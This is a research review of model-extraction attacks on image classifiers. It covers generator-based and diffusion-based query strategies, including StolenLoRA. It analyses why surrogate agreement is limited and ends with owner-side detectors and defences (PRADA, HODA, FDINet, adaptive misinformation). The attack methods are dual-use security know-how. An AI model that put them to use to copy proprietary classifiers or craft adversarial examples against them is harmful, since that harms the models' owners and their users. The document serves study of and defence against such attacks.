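| Dataset | Target | DFME, probabilities | Two surrogates, probabilities | DFME, labels | Two surrogates, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
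| Fashion-MNIST | 93.8 | 85.2 | 91.2 | 48.9 | 80.5 |
| GTSRB | 97.2 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 85.7 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 88.1 | 91.3 | 68.4 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.0 | 26.5 | 45.3 | 6.9 | 9.8 |

With hard labels, the second surrogate raised accuracy by 32 points on Fashion-MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The GTSRB result implies that surrogate and target agreed on at least 90.4% of test photographs, though the attacker had not seen any road signs. But on CIFAR-100, the surrogate's accuracy was below 10% after 20 million hard labels. Beetham and colleagues explain that their objective does not force the generator to cover all classes, which matters more when there are many classes.

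DFMS-HL does enforce this, and it reached 35.8% on CIFAR-100 and 79.6% on CIFAR-10 when rerun. The paper reporting the rerun compares the CIFAR-10 result with a published figure of 85.9%, which comes from a smaller target network. The published result for the same architecture is 84.5%, about five points above the rerun. Training the finished DFMS-HL surrogate for another million queries with the two-surrogate method raised the rerun's result to 85.1%.

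Generated queries were especially useful for preparing adversarial examples. Beetham and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images in many small steps, changing each pixel by at most 3/255 overall. Examples crafted on the two-surrogate copy succeeded 91.0% of the time when the target had returned probabilities and 62.2% when it had returned labels. Examples crafted on a separate network trained on the target's own training data succeeded only 55.0% of the time. Real images alone can produce an accurate classifier, but the answers to millions of queries seem to bring the surrogate's gradients closer to the target's.

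*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) goes further, claiming to copy a target's resistance to adversarial examples from hard labels alone. Query budgets have stayed high. *CaBaGe* tests attacks in two settings from earlier papers, one with up to 2 million queries and the other, from the 2023 attack DisGUIDE, with more than 8 million.

### Images from a pretrained diffusion model

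Attackers can avoid training a generator by using one that already exists. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains that fits a written description, or prompt. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, attack a classifier in three steps:

1. They give the diffusion model prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by a class name, and collect 200,000 images.
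2. They train the surrogate on these images, using the class name in each prompt as the label. This takes no queries.
3. They submit a small, class-balanced selection of the images to the target and train the surrogate further on its hard labels.

On CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries produced a surrogate with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for the target. With the same budget, the surrogates from DisGUIDE, DFME and three similar attacks were barely better than guessing, because 5,000 queries are far too few to train a generator.

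However, the surrogate gained most of its accuracy before querying the target, reaching 80.6% after step 2. The target's 5,000 answers added about one point, and 200,000 answers raised accuracy to 87.9%. (The paper also gives 87% for 5,000 queries, which conflicts with its results table.) The answers mattered more with 100 classes, where 150,000 queries raised accuracy from 45.5% to 60.5%.

A surrogate trained without querying the target is an independent classifier for the same task, not a copy, and the attacker could have trained it before the target existed. The two models' accuracies imply that it agrees with the CIFAR-10 target on between 74.5% and 86.7% of images, but it can share the target's mistakes only by coincidence or because the same images are difficult for both to classify. Queries may have raised agreement more than accuracy, but Shi and colleagues report only accuracy. The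 same limitation applies to their most striking query budgets. A surrogate for one subset of ImageNet reached 73.6% accuracy with 30 queries, but 30 hard labels can reveal very little about a deep network.

Without step 2, a surrogate trained on the 5,000 answers alone reached 47.9%. This fits the earlier comparison in *Attackers Can Do Better*, where generated images were much less useful per query than CIFAR-10 photographs.

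### StolenLoRA and adapted classifiers

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fits a pretrained network to a new task by keeping its weights fixed and training only a few small matrices added to its layers. If the pretrained network is public, an attacker can download it and then has to copy only the added matrices.

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, attack such classifiers with generated images. A language model expands each class name into varied prompts that specify the subject, background, angle, lighting and style, and a diffusion model draws one image for each. In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker submits all the images. The other version is more selective:

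1. The attacker trains a first surrogate on a few images per class, with the class names as labels.
2. The surrogate classifies a new batch of generated images.
3. If it predicts the class named in the prompt with at least 95% confidence, the attacker keeps that label without a query.
4. From the remaining images, the attacker submits those with the lowest confidence.
5. The surrogate trains on both groups, and its own predictions gradually adjust the labels. The attacker then returns to step 2.

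Wang and colleagues compared StolenLoRA with several attacks that use real photographs. Every attack had 10,000 queries, and the targets returned probabilities. The closest match to StolenLoRA is E³, whose attacker also knows the class names and uses them to select images from 3 million captioned web photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Same" means that the surrogate and target started from the same pretrained network, and "different" means that they did not.

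| Dataset | Target | Photographs, same | Generated, same | Photographs, different | Generated, different | Generated and selective, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 88.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 17.6 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 94.5 | 82.4 | 87.6 | 48.2 | 51.8 | 65.0 |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5 | 81.4 | 82.4 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 65.1 |
| Food | 91.1 | 79.7 | 79.0 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
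| Flowers | 98.7 | 80.7 | 93.7 | 48.3 | 59.3 | 61.2 |

Generated images did better than selected photographs in nine of the ten comparisons between the simpler attack and E³. The lead was largest for birds and flowers, perhaps because a general collection of web photographs contains few examples of each species, while a diffusion model can generate as many as the attacker wants. The lead was small for indoor scenes and food. On food, submitting random photographs gave 82.5% accuracy when both models shared a pretrained network, which was higher than either version of StolenLoRA achieved.

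Using the same pretrained network as the target mattered more than the choice of images. With a different one, the simpler attack lost between 23 and 36 points. *StolenLoRA* reports a success rate of 96.60% on indoor scenes with the same network, and at best 76.09% with different networks. Its abstract, however, gives the rate as up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios", meaning with different pretrained networks. Wang and colleagues define success rate as the surrogate's accuracy divided by the target's, so it doesn't measure agreement.

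### How much real data remains

A pretrained diffusion model has learned from a huge collection of captioned real images, so an attacker who uses one still benefits from photographs that others collected. The results therefore show that the attacker no longer has to find real images, but not that extraction can work without them. The threat is still real, because such models are free or cheap to use.

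The attacker also needs to know what the classes are. Shi and colleagues put the class names into their prompts, and Wang and colleagues assume that a service's description reveals them. That assumption is reasonable for birds and food, but a factory's classifier might return only codes for defects, and a diffusion model may never have learned what those defects look like. Both papers tested classes with familiar names from public datasets, which suit a pretrained generator best. An attacker who trains a generator from scratch doesn't need the names. Beetham and colleagues ran their attack without giving the surrogates even the number of classes, adding each class when the target first returned it, and reached 75.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with hard labels.

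Extracting a model with neither real images nor class names is expensive. At Google's 2016 price, DFME's 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 would cost $10,000. At the rate Correia-Silva and colleagues paid Microsoft, they would cost about $2,000, roughly what Shafran and colleagues estimate it would cost to have people label the entire dataset. DFME also uses 400 queries per training image, compared with two or three in the attacks of Juuti and colleagues.

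## What besides the queries limits agreement, and what does a high score leave out?

In *StolenLoRA*, the choice of pretrained network mattered more than the choice of images. Even with the same images, agreement can also depend on the architecture and training settings the attacker chooses for the surrogate, and on the kind of answer the interface returns.

### Training settings

Juuti and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the number of passes over the data and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The attacker can follow a rule of thumb, copy the target's settings, or search for good settings by cross-validation on the labelled seeds.

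The search covered learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and from 10 to 320 passes over the training data. It tried the four extreme combinations, then 11 random ones, then 15 chosen because a statistical model's predictions for them were either promising or uncertain. Five-fold cross-validation trains five surrogates per combination, so the 30 combinations take 150 short trainings. The search needs no extra queries, because the attacker has already stored the target's outputs for the seed images.

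On MNIST, before any synthetic queries, searching for training settings gave higher agreement and transferability than using the target's own settings. The target's settings were meant for training on about 54,000 digits, while the surrogate started with 100, so an attacker may gain little from learning how the owner trained the target. The full attack took an average of 26 minutes with the search, 18 with the target's settings and 4.5 with the fixed settings of Papernot and colleagues.

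Juuti and colleagues also used dropout when training the surrogates in the search, which may explain part of the search's large lead over the fixed settings on 100 digits. They do not report results for the search without dropout.

### Labels or probabilities

Probabilities hardly raised agreement when Juuti and colleagues used natural seeds, but they helped much more when Pal and colleagues submitted unrelated photographs. The way a surrogate learns from an answer can explain much of this difference. With the usual training loss, each step pushes the surrogate's raw score for class c in proportion to

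t_c − s_c

where t_c is the number the attacker has for that class and s_c is the surrogate's probability. A hard label sets t_c to 1 for the named class and 0 for the others.

If the target gives a clear photograph of a stop sign a probability of 0.98 for "stop", replacing the probabilities with a hard label changes that value by only 0.02. If it gives a photograph of a teapot 0.40 for "stop", 0.35 for "yield" and 0.25 for "limit", the hard label raises the first value by 0.60 and sets the other two to 0. Juuti and colleagues used natural digits and road signs, which their targets classified with 98% and 95% accuracy, so most of the probabilities were probably already close to hard labels.

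Hard labels cost the attacker even more when there are hundreds of classes, or when the attack needs probabilities to train a generator.

In *PRADA*, probabilities gave better transferability than labels but added at most three points of agreement. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of the field by Oliynyk and colleagues, cites *PRADA* among the papers showing that probabilities give better results than labels, which fits its transferability results better than its agreement results.

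### The surrogate's architecture

An attacker who does not know the target's architecture may choose a surrogate that is too simple or too complex. To test the effect, Juuti and colleagues trained MNIST targets with one to five layers and attacked each with surrogates of all five depths. They ran each attack ten times, using the target's training settings and seven rounds of single-step augmentation.

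Surrogates with at least as many layers as the target almost always reached agreement as high as or higher than simpler ones. Some simpler surrogates ended with lower agreement than they had before the synthetic queries. Juuti and colleagues explain that a simple network cannot represent all the decision boundaries of a complex one, however many answers it trains on.

Transferability followed a different pattern. The table shows the percentage of non-targeted adversarial examples that fooled the target, calculated from the published relative changes.

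| Target | 1-layer surrogate | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 99 | 99 | 65 | 53 | 61 |
| 2 layers | 19 | 65 | 17 | 16 | 25 |
| 3 layers | 12 | 12 | 78 | 40 | 37 |
| 4 layers | 10 | 15 | 27 | 36 | 36 |
| 5 layers | 5 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 16 |

Adversarial examples transferred less well in 19 of the 20 pairs with mismatched architectures, though the difference was negligible in two of them. Against the two-layer target, using a four-layer surrogate cut the success rate from 65% to 16%. An attacker who wants agreement can therefore choose a larger network to be safe, but finding out the target's architecture is more useful when the goal is adversarial examples.

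Layer count is a crude measure of complexity. The three-layer network has 1.09 million parameters, more than twice as many as the four- or five-layer network.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues argue that the surrogate's architecture should suit the attacker's data rather than match the target's architecture. They attacked three CIFAR-10 targets, each with 180 combinations of surrogate, images, query budget and query strategy. When they queried a ResNet-34 target with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a smaller ResNet-18 surrogate reached 82.5% agreement and a ResNet-34 surrogate reached 78.7%. At 45,000 queries, the ResNet-34 surrogate was ahead by 0.1 percentage points. A large network may need more data before its extra capacity helps.

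### Agreement from pretrained weights

A pretrained surrogate already computes useful features and needs only a few labelled images to connect them to the target's classes. If a paper compares it with a surrogate trained from scratch, agreement that seems to come from the queries may have come from the pretrained weights.

*Attackers Can Do Better* shows how large this effect can be. One surrogate, a small convolutional network called SimpleNet, started from random weights, and the other, ResNet-18, started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives their percentage agreement with a SimpleNet target that returned hard labels.

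| Queries | CIFAR-10 images, SimpleNet | CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 | Generated images, SimpleNet | Generated images, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.4 | 81.3 | 23.1 | 65.9 |
| 10,000 | 79.9 | 90.0 | 48.6 | 72.9 |
| 45,000 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 68.4 | 78.8 |

The pretrained surrogate reached higher agreement with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images than the other surrogate did with 10,000. The two surrogates also differ in architecture, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

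At 1,000 queries, the pretrained surrogate's agreement with the target was 30.9 points higher than that of the surrogate trained from scratch, and 30.5 of those points came from images that both the pretrained surrogate and the target classified correctly. Pretraining made the surrogate better at classifying animals and vehicles but hardly helped it copy the target's mistakes. At 45,000 queries, it shared only 23% of those mistakes, compared with 44% for the surrogate trained from scratch.

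Pretraining also contributed to the paper's main result, agreement above 75% after 10,000 queries with generated images. Oliynyk and colleagues present this as evidence that attacks without real data do not need millions of queries. To get it, they used the pretrained ResNet-18 and an algorithm that selected which images to submit. Without the selection, the pretrained surrogate reached 72.9% agreement with the SimpleNet target, and a surrogate trained from scratch reached 48.6%.

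They also advise attackers to train the surrogate the same way as the target, from scratch or from pretrained weights. With 45,000 generated images, their SimpleNet surrogate reached about 68% agreement with both targets trained from scratch but 51% with the pretrained one, which shows that a surrogate without pretraining copies a pretrained target poorly. Attackers still have no reason from this result to give up pretraining when the target lacks it, because with 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, both pretrained surrogates agreed more with every target than SimpleNet did.

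### Why the target's own training data is not enough

The table shows the experiment in *Attackers Can Do Better* that comes closest to giving an attacker the target's training images, architecture and answers. Each surrogate had the target's architecture and trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, apparently the same ones the target trained on. The last two columns show how often the surrogate gave the target's label when that label was right and when it was wrong.

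| Target | Target accuracy | Agreement | Target right | Target wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.8% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.6% | 93.5% | 98.4% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.1% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 51.4% |

If a is the target's accuracy, and p and q are the shares in the last two columns, then

agreement = a × p + (1 − a) × q

For SimpleNet this is 0.918 × 0.948 + 0.082 × 0.436, or 90.6%. Because q is much smaller than p, targets that make fewer mistakes are easier to copy. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits agreement, but agreement can slightly exceed it. Their ResNet-34 surrogate reached 91.95% agreement with the SimpleNet target, whose accuracy is 91.76%. They also list an attack by Pape and colleagues that reached 94.09% agreement with a target whose accuracy is 93.70%.

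One likely reason for the low q is that the target's answers to its own training images nearly match the true labels, so they contain little information about its errors on new images. The surrogate of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch reached 96.7% accuracy, higher than its target, but the two models disagree on every image that the surrogate gets right and the target gets wrong.

Training also starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that small variations in how graphics processors calculate are enough to prevent identical models. Retraining is therefore unlikely to reproduce the target exactly.

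An invented example shows the effect on agreement. Suppose that 10% of test images are hard, and that on each of them a training run produces one label with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. Two independent runs then agree on a hard image with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

If the surrogate and target agree on 58% of the hard images, which make up 10% of the total, and on all the others, overall agreement is 90% + 5.8% = 95.8%. An attacker could train many surrogates and use their most common label for each image, which would match the target on 70% of the hard images and raise agreement to 97%. More training runs could not raise it further, because only the target's answers to those images, or to very similar ones, can show which label the target happened to learn.

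The target network's depth may also limit agreement. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that, for some learning methods, the number of samples needed to reach high agreement with a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with its depth. The proof covers methods that use their data only through noisy averages, which include common forms of gradient descent. Trained networks don't have random weights, so this is a worst case rather than a prediction for image classifiers.

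### Similar scores, different predictions

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) examines how much surrogates can differ when they agree with the target about equally. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji trained one target per dataset and extracted a surrogate with each of two attacks. They then made variants of each surrogate by applying dropout after training, randomly switching off 1% to 10% of its units. They sampled 5,000 variants at each dropout rate for the image and census datasets.

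They compared the variants with a reference surrogate in two ways. Discrepancy is the share of test inputs on which the variant that disagrees most with the reference differs from it. Ambiguity is the share on which at least one variant differs from the reference.

For the three medical image datasets, both the targets and the surrogates were pretrained ResNet-50 networks. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, agreement with the target stayed close to 96% at every dropout rate. Ambiguity rose from 30% to 72% with one attack and from 33% to 74% with the other, while discrepancy stayed below 4.35%. On retinal scans, one attack gave about 92% agreement and 73% to 79% ambiguity at dropout rates of up to 3%.

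An ambiguity of 72% means that at least one variant differed from the reference on 72% of the X-rays, not that two surrogates disagree on that many. No single variant differed from the reference on more than 4.35% of the X-rays, but different variants differed on different X-rays, so 17 variants could be enough to reach 72%. With 5,000 variants, even very rare changes add up. On one census task, ambiguity was between 40% and 100% at low dropout rates, although discrepancy was close to zero.

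Discrepancy better indicates what an attacker would notice after replacing one surrogate with another. It still matters for individual cases, since a few percent of patients could receive a different diagnosis.

Baltz and colleagues also found that fairness varied among surrogates with similar agreement. They used census data on income, employment and moving house, and compared predictions for people recorded as White with those for people recorded as Black or African American. One measure, equal opportunity, is the difference between the groups in how often the model correctly predicts a positive outcome. In the results section, fairness varies more for income and employment than for moving house, but the discussion names income and moving house.

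Agreement can hide such differences because it does not show who receives the changed predictions. If a surrogate differs from the target on 20 of 1,000 people, agreement is 98%. But if all 20 belong to a group of 100, a fifth of that group receives a different prediction. The image experiments did not test fairness, so it is unclear how far this applies to image classifiers.

Dropout variants also all come from one surrogate, so they are not separate copies of the target. An attacker would normally switch dropout off before using the surrogate. Baltz and colleagues call their results conservative because the variants cover only models close to that surrogate. Repeating the whole attack from different random initial weights would test this directly.

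### The score an attacker can measure

Researchers measure agreement on test images from the target's own task, which an attacker may not have. An attacker can set aside some of their own images for testing instead, but Oliynyk and colleagues found that this can be misleading. They compared 45,000 generated images with 45,000 from CINIC-10, a dataset of real images with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The table shows agreement between ResNet-18 surrogates and the SimpleNet target.

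| Attacker's images | Agreement on attacker's held-out images | Agreement on CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 90.8% | 78.8% |
| CINIC-10 | 76.0% | 87.8% |

The attacker would pick the wrong surrogate. The generated images were easier to classify than the CIFAR-10 test images, while the CINIC-10 images were harder.

### What published evaluations omit

In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk and colleagues argue that two attacks are comparable only if the attackers know the same things. Sorting the 47 papers by four kinds of image data, three kinds of answers, and whether the surrogate has the target's architecture gives 24 combinations. No combination has more than 11 papers, a quarter have none, and more than half have three or fewer.

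Papers in the same group may still differ in pretraining, which the sorting leaves out because too few papers report it. Only 7 of the 47 papers state whether the target was pretrained, and 18 state whether the surrogate was.

No measure of success appears in every paper, though accuracy is the most common. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists 44 earlier papers in a table, and 26 of them report accuracy but not agreement. Twelve of the 47 papers in the review report transferability, with limits on pixel change that range from 0.01 to 0.90.

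The range of tasks is also narrow. All but two of the 47 papers attack classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only eight use CIFAR-100. None tests newer architectures such as vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that authors:

- state what the attacker knows, including the kind of answers and any pretrained models;
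- report both accuracy and agreement, along with the target's accuracy;
- count validation images that the target labels as part of the query budget;
- check whether the attacker's images overlap with the target's training or test data;
- leave standard test sets intact and test each new part of an attack separately.

They also distinguish the query budget from the number of queries an attack needs, because agreement may stop rising long before the budget runs out.

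### A fair comparison of two seed strategies

The MetaMind experiment compared drawn and scanned seeds but used unequal numbers of them. A fairer test would start with ten images per digit from each source. Both attacks would query the same target, which must not have trained on any of the seeds, and receive the same kind of answers. They would also use the same surrogate architecture, starting weights, rule for making synthetic images, step size and total number of queries.

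The training settings are harder to match, because a learning rate that suits scans may not suit drawings. The experimenter should therefore use the same search procedure and computing time for both, rather than the same settings. The number of training steps should also match at each stage.

The test images should exclude both seed sets. A second test could use digits from another source, such as the US Postal Service scans that Juuti and colleagues used to simulate honest customers. It would show how much the MNIST seeds gain from coming from the same collection as the first test's images.

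The experimenter would also need to repeat the attack with new seed sets and new random weights. Suppose agreement varies between repetitions with a standard deviation of 3 points. With ten repetitions per strategy, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

3 × √(2/10) ≈ 1.3 points

so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance, while a five-point lead probably would not be. By comparison, the standard error from using 10,000 test images is about 0.4 points when agreement is 80%, so more repetitions would help more than more test images.

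Two more surrogates, trained without the target's answers, would show how much those answers contribute. One would train on the seeds with their true labels. The other would train on the seeds and the synthetic images, with each synthetic image given the true label of its seed. Their agreement with the target would measure how closely an attacker could match the target without any queries.

The experimenter should also report agreement separately for images the target gets wrong. An MNIST target with 98% accuracy makes only about 200 mistakes on 10,000 test images. If a surrogate shares half of them, the standard error of that share is about 3.5 percentage points, so even a fairly large difference between the strategies could be due to chance.

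## Can the owner of a classifier detect or blunt these attacks?

Although the owner of a target model cannot see the surrogate, they see every query and decide how to answer it. They can therefore look for signs of extraction in an account's queries, give wrong answers to suspicious images, or make answers harder to obtain. They can also train the target to respond distinctively to certain images, which can help them recognise a stolen copy later.

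### The regular spacing of synthetic queries

Jacobian-based augmentation moves every pixel of an earlier image by the same step λ. If no pixel reaches the limit of the valid range, the straight-line distance between the new image x′ and the earlier image x is

‖x′ − x‖ = λ × √d

where d is the number of pixel values. With λ = 0.1, this distance is 2.8 for every MNIST digit and 5.5 for every GTSRB photograph, whatever the image shows. Clipping shortens some steps, and iterative methods move some pixels less than others, but the distances still cluster around a few values. The distances between natural images vary much more smoothly.

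Juuti and colleagues used this difference to build a detector, also called PRADA. It does not judge images one at a time. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the detector assumes that the distances between an honest customer's queries do too. It processes each query as follows:

1. The target assigns the new image to class c, and the detector measures the distance from this image to each image it has stored for that class.
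2. It adds the smallest of these distances to a list D.
3. It stores the new image only if this distance is above a limit, which it sets at the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances recorded for the stored images. This keeps near-duplicates out of memory.
4. Once D holds more than 100 distances, the detector sets aside any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean.
5. It applies the Shapiro–Wilk test for normality to the rest, and raises an alarm if the result W is below a threshold δ.

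The test computes

W = (Σ a_i · d_(i))² / Σ (d_i − m)²

where d_(i) are the distances in ascending order, m is their mean, and the constants a_i come from the values one would expect in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve. With only three distances, the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. The evenly spread distances 1.8, 2.8 and 3.8 give W = 1. If two of the three are identical, as in 2.8, 2.8 and 5.8, W falls to 0.75, the lowest value possible with three distances.

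### How soon PRADA raises an alarm

The owner sets δ by running the detector on honest queries and choosing the highest value that causes no false alarms. To simulate honest customers, Juuti and colleagues drew 6,000 images at a time from MNIST, GTSRB, two similar datasets (US postal digits and Belgian road signs) and random pixels. The table shows how many queries each attack made before the detector raised an alarm at different values of δ, with the false-alarm rates in the last row.

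| Attack | MNIST, δ = 0.95 | MNIST, δ = 0.96 | GTSRB, δ = 0.87 | GTSRB, δ = 0.90 | GTSRB, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 120 | 120 | 430 | 430 | 430 |
| T-RND, large step | 140 | 130 | missed | missed | 440 |
| COLOR | not tested | not tested | 550 | 480 | 440 |
| Line search | 5,560 | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| False alarms | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1%, without photo sequences |

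The attack of Papernot and colleagues began with 100 natural seeds on MNIST and 430 on GTSRB, so PRADA flagged it almost as soon as the synthetic queries started. The line search began after 5,000 random images, and PRADA flagged it soon afterwards. These tests treat random pixels as benign queries, so PRADA is not meant to react to the random images themselves.

On GTSRB, the detector caught the large-step T-RND attack only at a threshold of 0.94, which also flags some honest users. Juuti and colleagues simulated a car approaching road signs by submitting 207 sequences of 30 photographs, each sequence showing one sign from a decreasing distance. Photographs are similar within a sequence but very different between sequences, so the distances between them do not fit a bell curve. At 0.94, these sequences caused many false alarms, which are not included in the table's 0.1%. An owner whose customers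 build driving systems would have to accept these false alarms or miss the attack.

The attacker also keeps what they learned from the seed images before an early alarm, and on MNIST those images were enough for 82.9% agreement. Blocking the account does more to prevent adversarial examples than to prevent copying, because T-RND's synthetic queries raised targeted transferability far more than they raised agreement.

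An attacker who knows how PRADA works can evade it, but Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one.

### Later tests of PRADA

*PRADA* claims to detect every extraction attack known at the time without false alarms. Two later papers tested the detector on other datasets and against newer attacks, and their results only partly support the claim.

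Sadeghzadeh and colleagues ran PRADA on their CIFAR-10 target. After 500 queries, it flagged 96.7% of attackers who used Jacobian-based augmentation and 94.2% of those who used T-RND. It flagged at most 4.4% of attackers who submitted photographs from CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The distances between these photographs look normal because the attackers did not alter them by a fixed step.

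Yao and colleagues tested their own detector, FDINet, alongside PRADA and SEAT, a 2021 detector that looks for accounts submitting many similar images. The table gives the percentage of attacks on a CIFAR-10 target that each detector flagged when it examined queries in batches of 500. DaST, like DFME, trains a generator to make its queries.

| Attack | PRADA | SEAT | FDINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-based augmentation | 100 | 91 | 91 |
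| T-RND | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| Knockoff Nets (photographs) | 28 | 55 | 90 |
| ActiveThief (photographs) | 39 | 45 | 92 |
| DFME (generated images) | 30 | 75 | 100 |
| DaST (generated images) | 19 | 77 | 100 |

PRADA again caught both attacks that alter seed images. But in all rows except DaST, it falsely flagged 36% of honest query batches, so it was less likely to flag Knockoff Nets than an honest customer. On the other three datasets, its false-alarm rate was between 1% and 9%.

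Yao and colleagues also report that PRADA detected nothing in batches of 50 queries. This is weak evidence about how well PRADA works, because it runs its test only after collecting more than 100 distances.

### HODA and the hardness of an image

To catch attackers who submit natural photographs, a detector has to compare the queries with the target's task instead of with each other. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' detector, HODA, does this by measuring how hard each image is for the target to learn.

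During training, the owner saves copies of the target at several stages. When a query arrives, every saved copy labels it. The image's hardness is the position, counting from 0, of the earliest copy after which the label no longer changes. If the first of five copies labels an image "frog" and the other four label it "cat", its hardness is 1. If only the last copy switches to "cat", its hardness is 4. The calculation doesn't require the true label.

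Images like those in the training data tend to have low hardness. Unrelated photographs and synthetic images usually have medium or high hardness, because the training data gives the target little reason to settle on one label early. HODA counts how many of an account's images fall at each level and compares the counts with those for normal images, using

distance = 1 − r

where r is the correlation between the two sets of counts. An invented example with 100 images per account shows the difference:

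| Hardness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Distance from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 60 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 5 | |
| Honest customer | 55 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 0.01 |
| Attacker | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 1.80 |

The owner sets the threshold by drawing 40,000 samples of normal images and taking the largest distance found. For five saved copies and 100 queries on CIFAR-10, this gave a threshold of 0.044, so HODA would flag the attacker in the example but not the customer.

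With 11 saved copies of the classifier, HODA flagged every simulated attacker after 100 queries on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a false-alarm rate of 0.02%. The attackers' methods included Jacobian-based augmentation, T-RND and submitting photographs from two unrelated pools. With five copies, HODA still caught all attackers who altered seed images, but only about 94% of those who submitted photographs to the CIFAR-10 target. The detector stores only a short list of counts for each account, but the owner must run five or 11 classifiers for every query instead of one.

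If the owner blocks an account after 100 queries, an attacker using unrelated photographs has very little to train on. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues trained surrogates on the CIFAR-10 target's answers to 100 such photographs, and the surrogates were about 17% accurate, compared with 79% to 80% after 50,000 queries.

The 0.02% false-alarm rate is optimistic because the simulated customers drew their images from the same test set that the owner used to define "normal". Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also simulated customers with images from STL-10, which shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes but takes its photographs from ImageNet. For these customers, the false-alarm rate was 5.27%. A service with 10,000 honest customers would falsely flag two of them at the lower rate and 527 at the higher one. At the higher rate, if the service also had ten attackers and HODA caught them all, fewer than 2% of the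 flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues report that raising the threshold to 0.25 would nearly eliminate these false alarms with almost no loss of detection. An owner would need a sample of real customer queries to make that adjustment.

### FDINet and distances between features

FDINet compares images by the features that the target computes from them. For each class, the owner chooses as anchors training images that the target classifies with high confidence. FDINet then measures each query's distance to every anchor of the predicted class at five layers of the target. With 100 anchors per class, as on CIFAR-10, each query yields 500 distances.

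A small neural network then uses these distances to classify the query as normal or suspicious. Yao and colleagues trained it with the target's training images as normal examples and a separate image collection as suspicious ones. Because a single query is weak evidence, FDINet raises an alarm only when the share of suspicious images in a batch exceeds a threshold, which the owner sets three standard deviations above the average share in batches from honest users.

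With batches of 50 queries, FDINet flagged 80% to 100% of attacks on CIFAR-10, with false-alarm rates of 1.7% to 4.1%. On GTSRB, it flagged 90% to 100%, with no false alarms. It caught every DFME attack on both datasets. DFME needs millions of queries, so an alarm after 50 would let the owner stop it near the start.

The results for photographs depend partly on how Yao and colleagues trained FDINet. In three of the four tasks, the suspicious examples it learned from came from the same collection as the attacker's photographs, although no individual images overlapped. A real owner would not know which collection an attacker would use. The fairest test is face recognition, where the detector and the attacker used different collections. FDINet still flagged 93% of both photograph-based attacks in that task, using batches of 500 queries, without false alarms.

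The results for generated images may not apply to newer attacks either. Yao and colleagues did not test any attack like *StolenLoRA*, which uses a diffusion model to produce realistic pictures of the target's classes.

FDINet can also look for colluding accounts by testing whether the feature distances of two suspicious accounts differ. In a simulated service with 100 customers, of whom 2 to 20 were colluding, it classified more than 91% of pairs correctly. The test treats the lack of a clear difference as a sign of collusion, so it can wrongly flag two unconnected attackers who use similar images. It often confused Knockoff Nets with ActiveThief for this reason.

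HODA and FDINet both depend on the attacker's images being unusual for the target, so an attacker who already has many images from the target's domain is hard to distinguish from an ordinary customer.

### Wrong answers for unfamiliar images

An owner can make the classifier's answers less useful instead of blocking an account. The mildest approach is to distort the probabilities but keep the most probable class the same. Honest users and attackers both still receive the classifier's top label, which the earlier sections showed is often enough for extraction. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) found in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* that one such defence lowered surrogate accuracy only slightly.

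Their own method gives deliberately wrong answers, but only to images that seem unfamiliar to the target. It uses the target's highest class probability as the signal, since this tends to be high for images like the training data and low for others. To widen the gap, they also train the target to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes when it sees images from an unrelated dataset. A second network learns to give wrong answers, and the service returns the mixture

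answer = (1 − α) × f(x) + α × g(x)

α = 1 / (1 + e^(1000 × (p − τ)))

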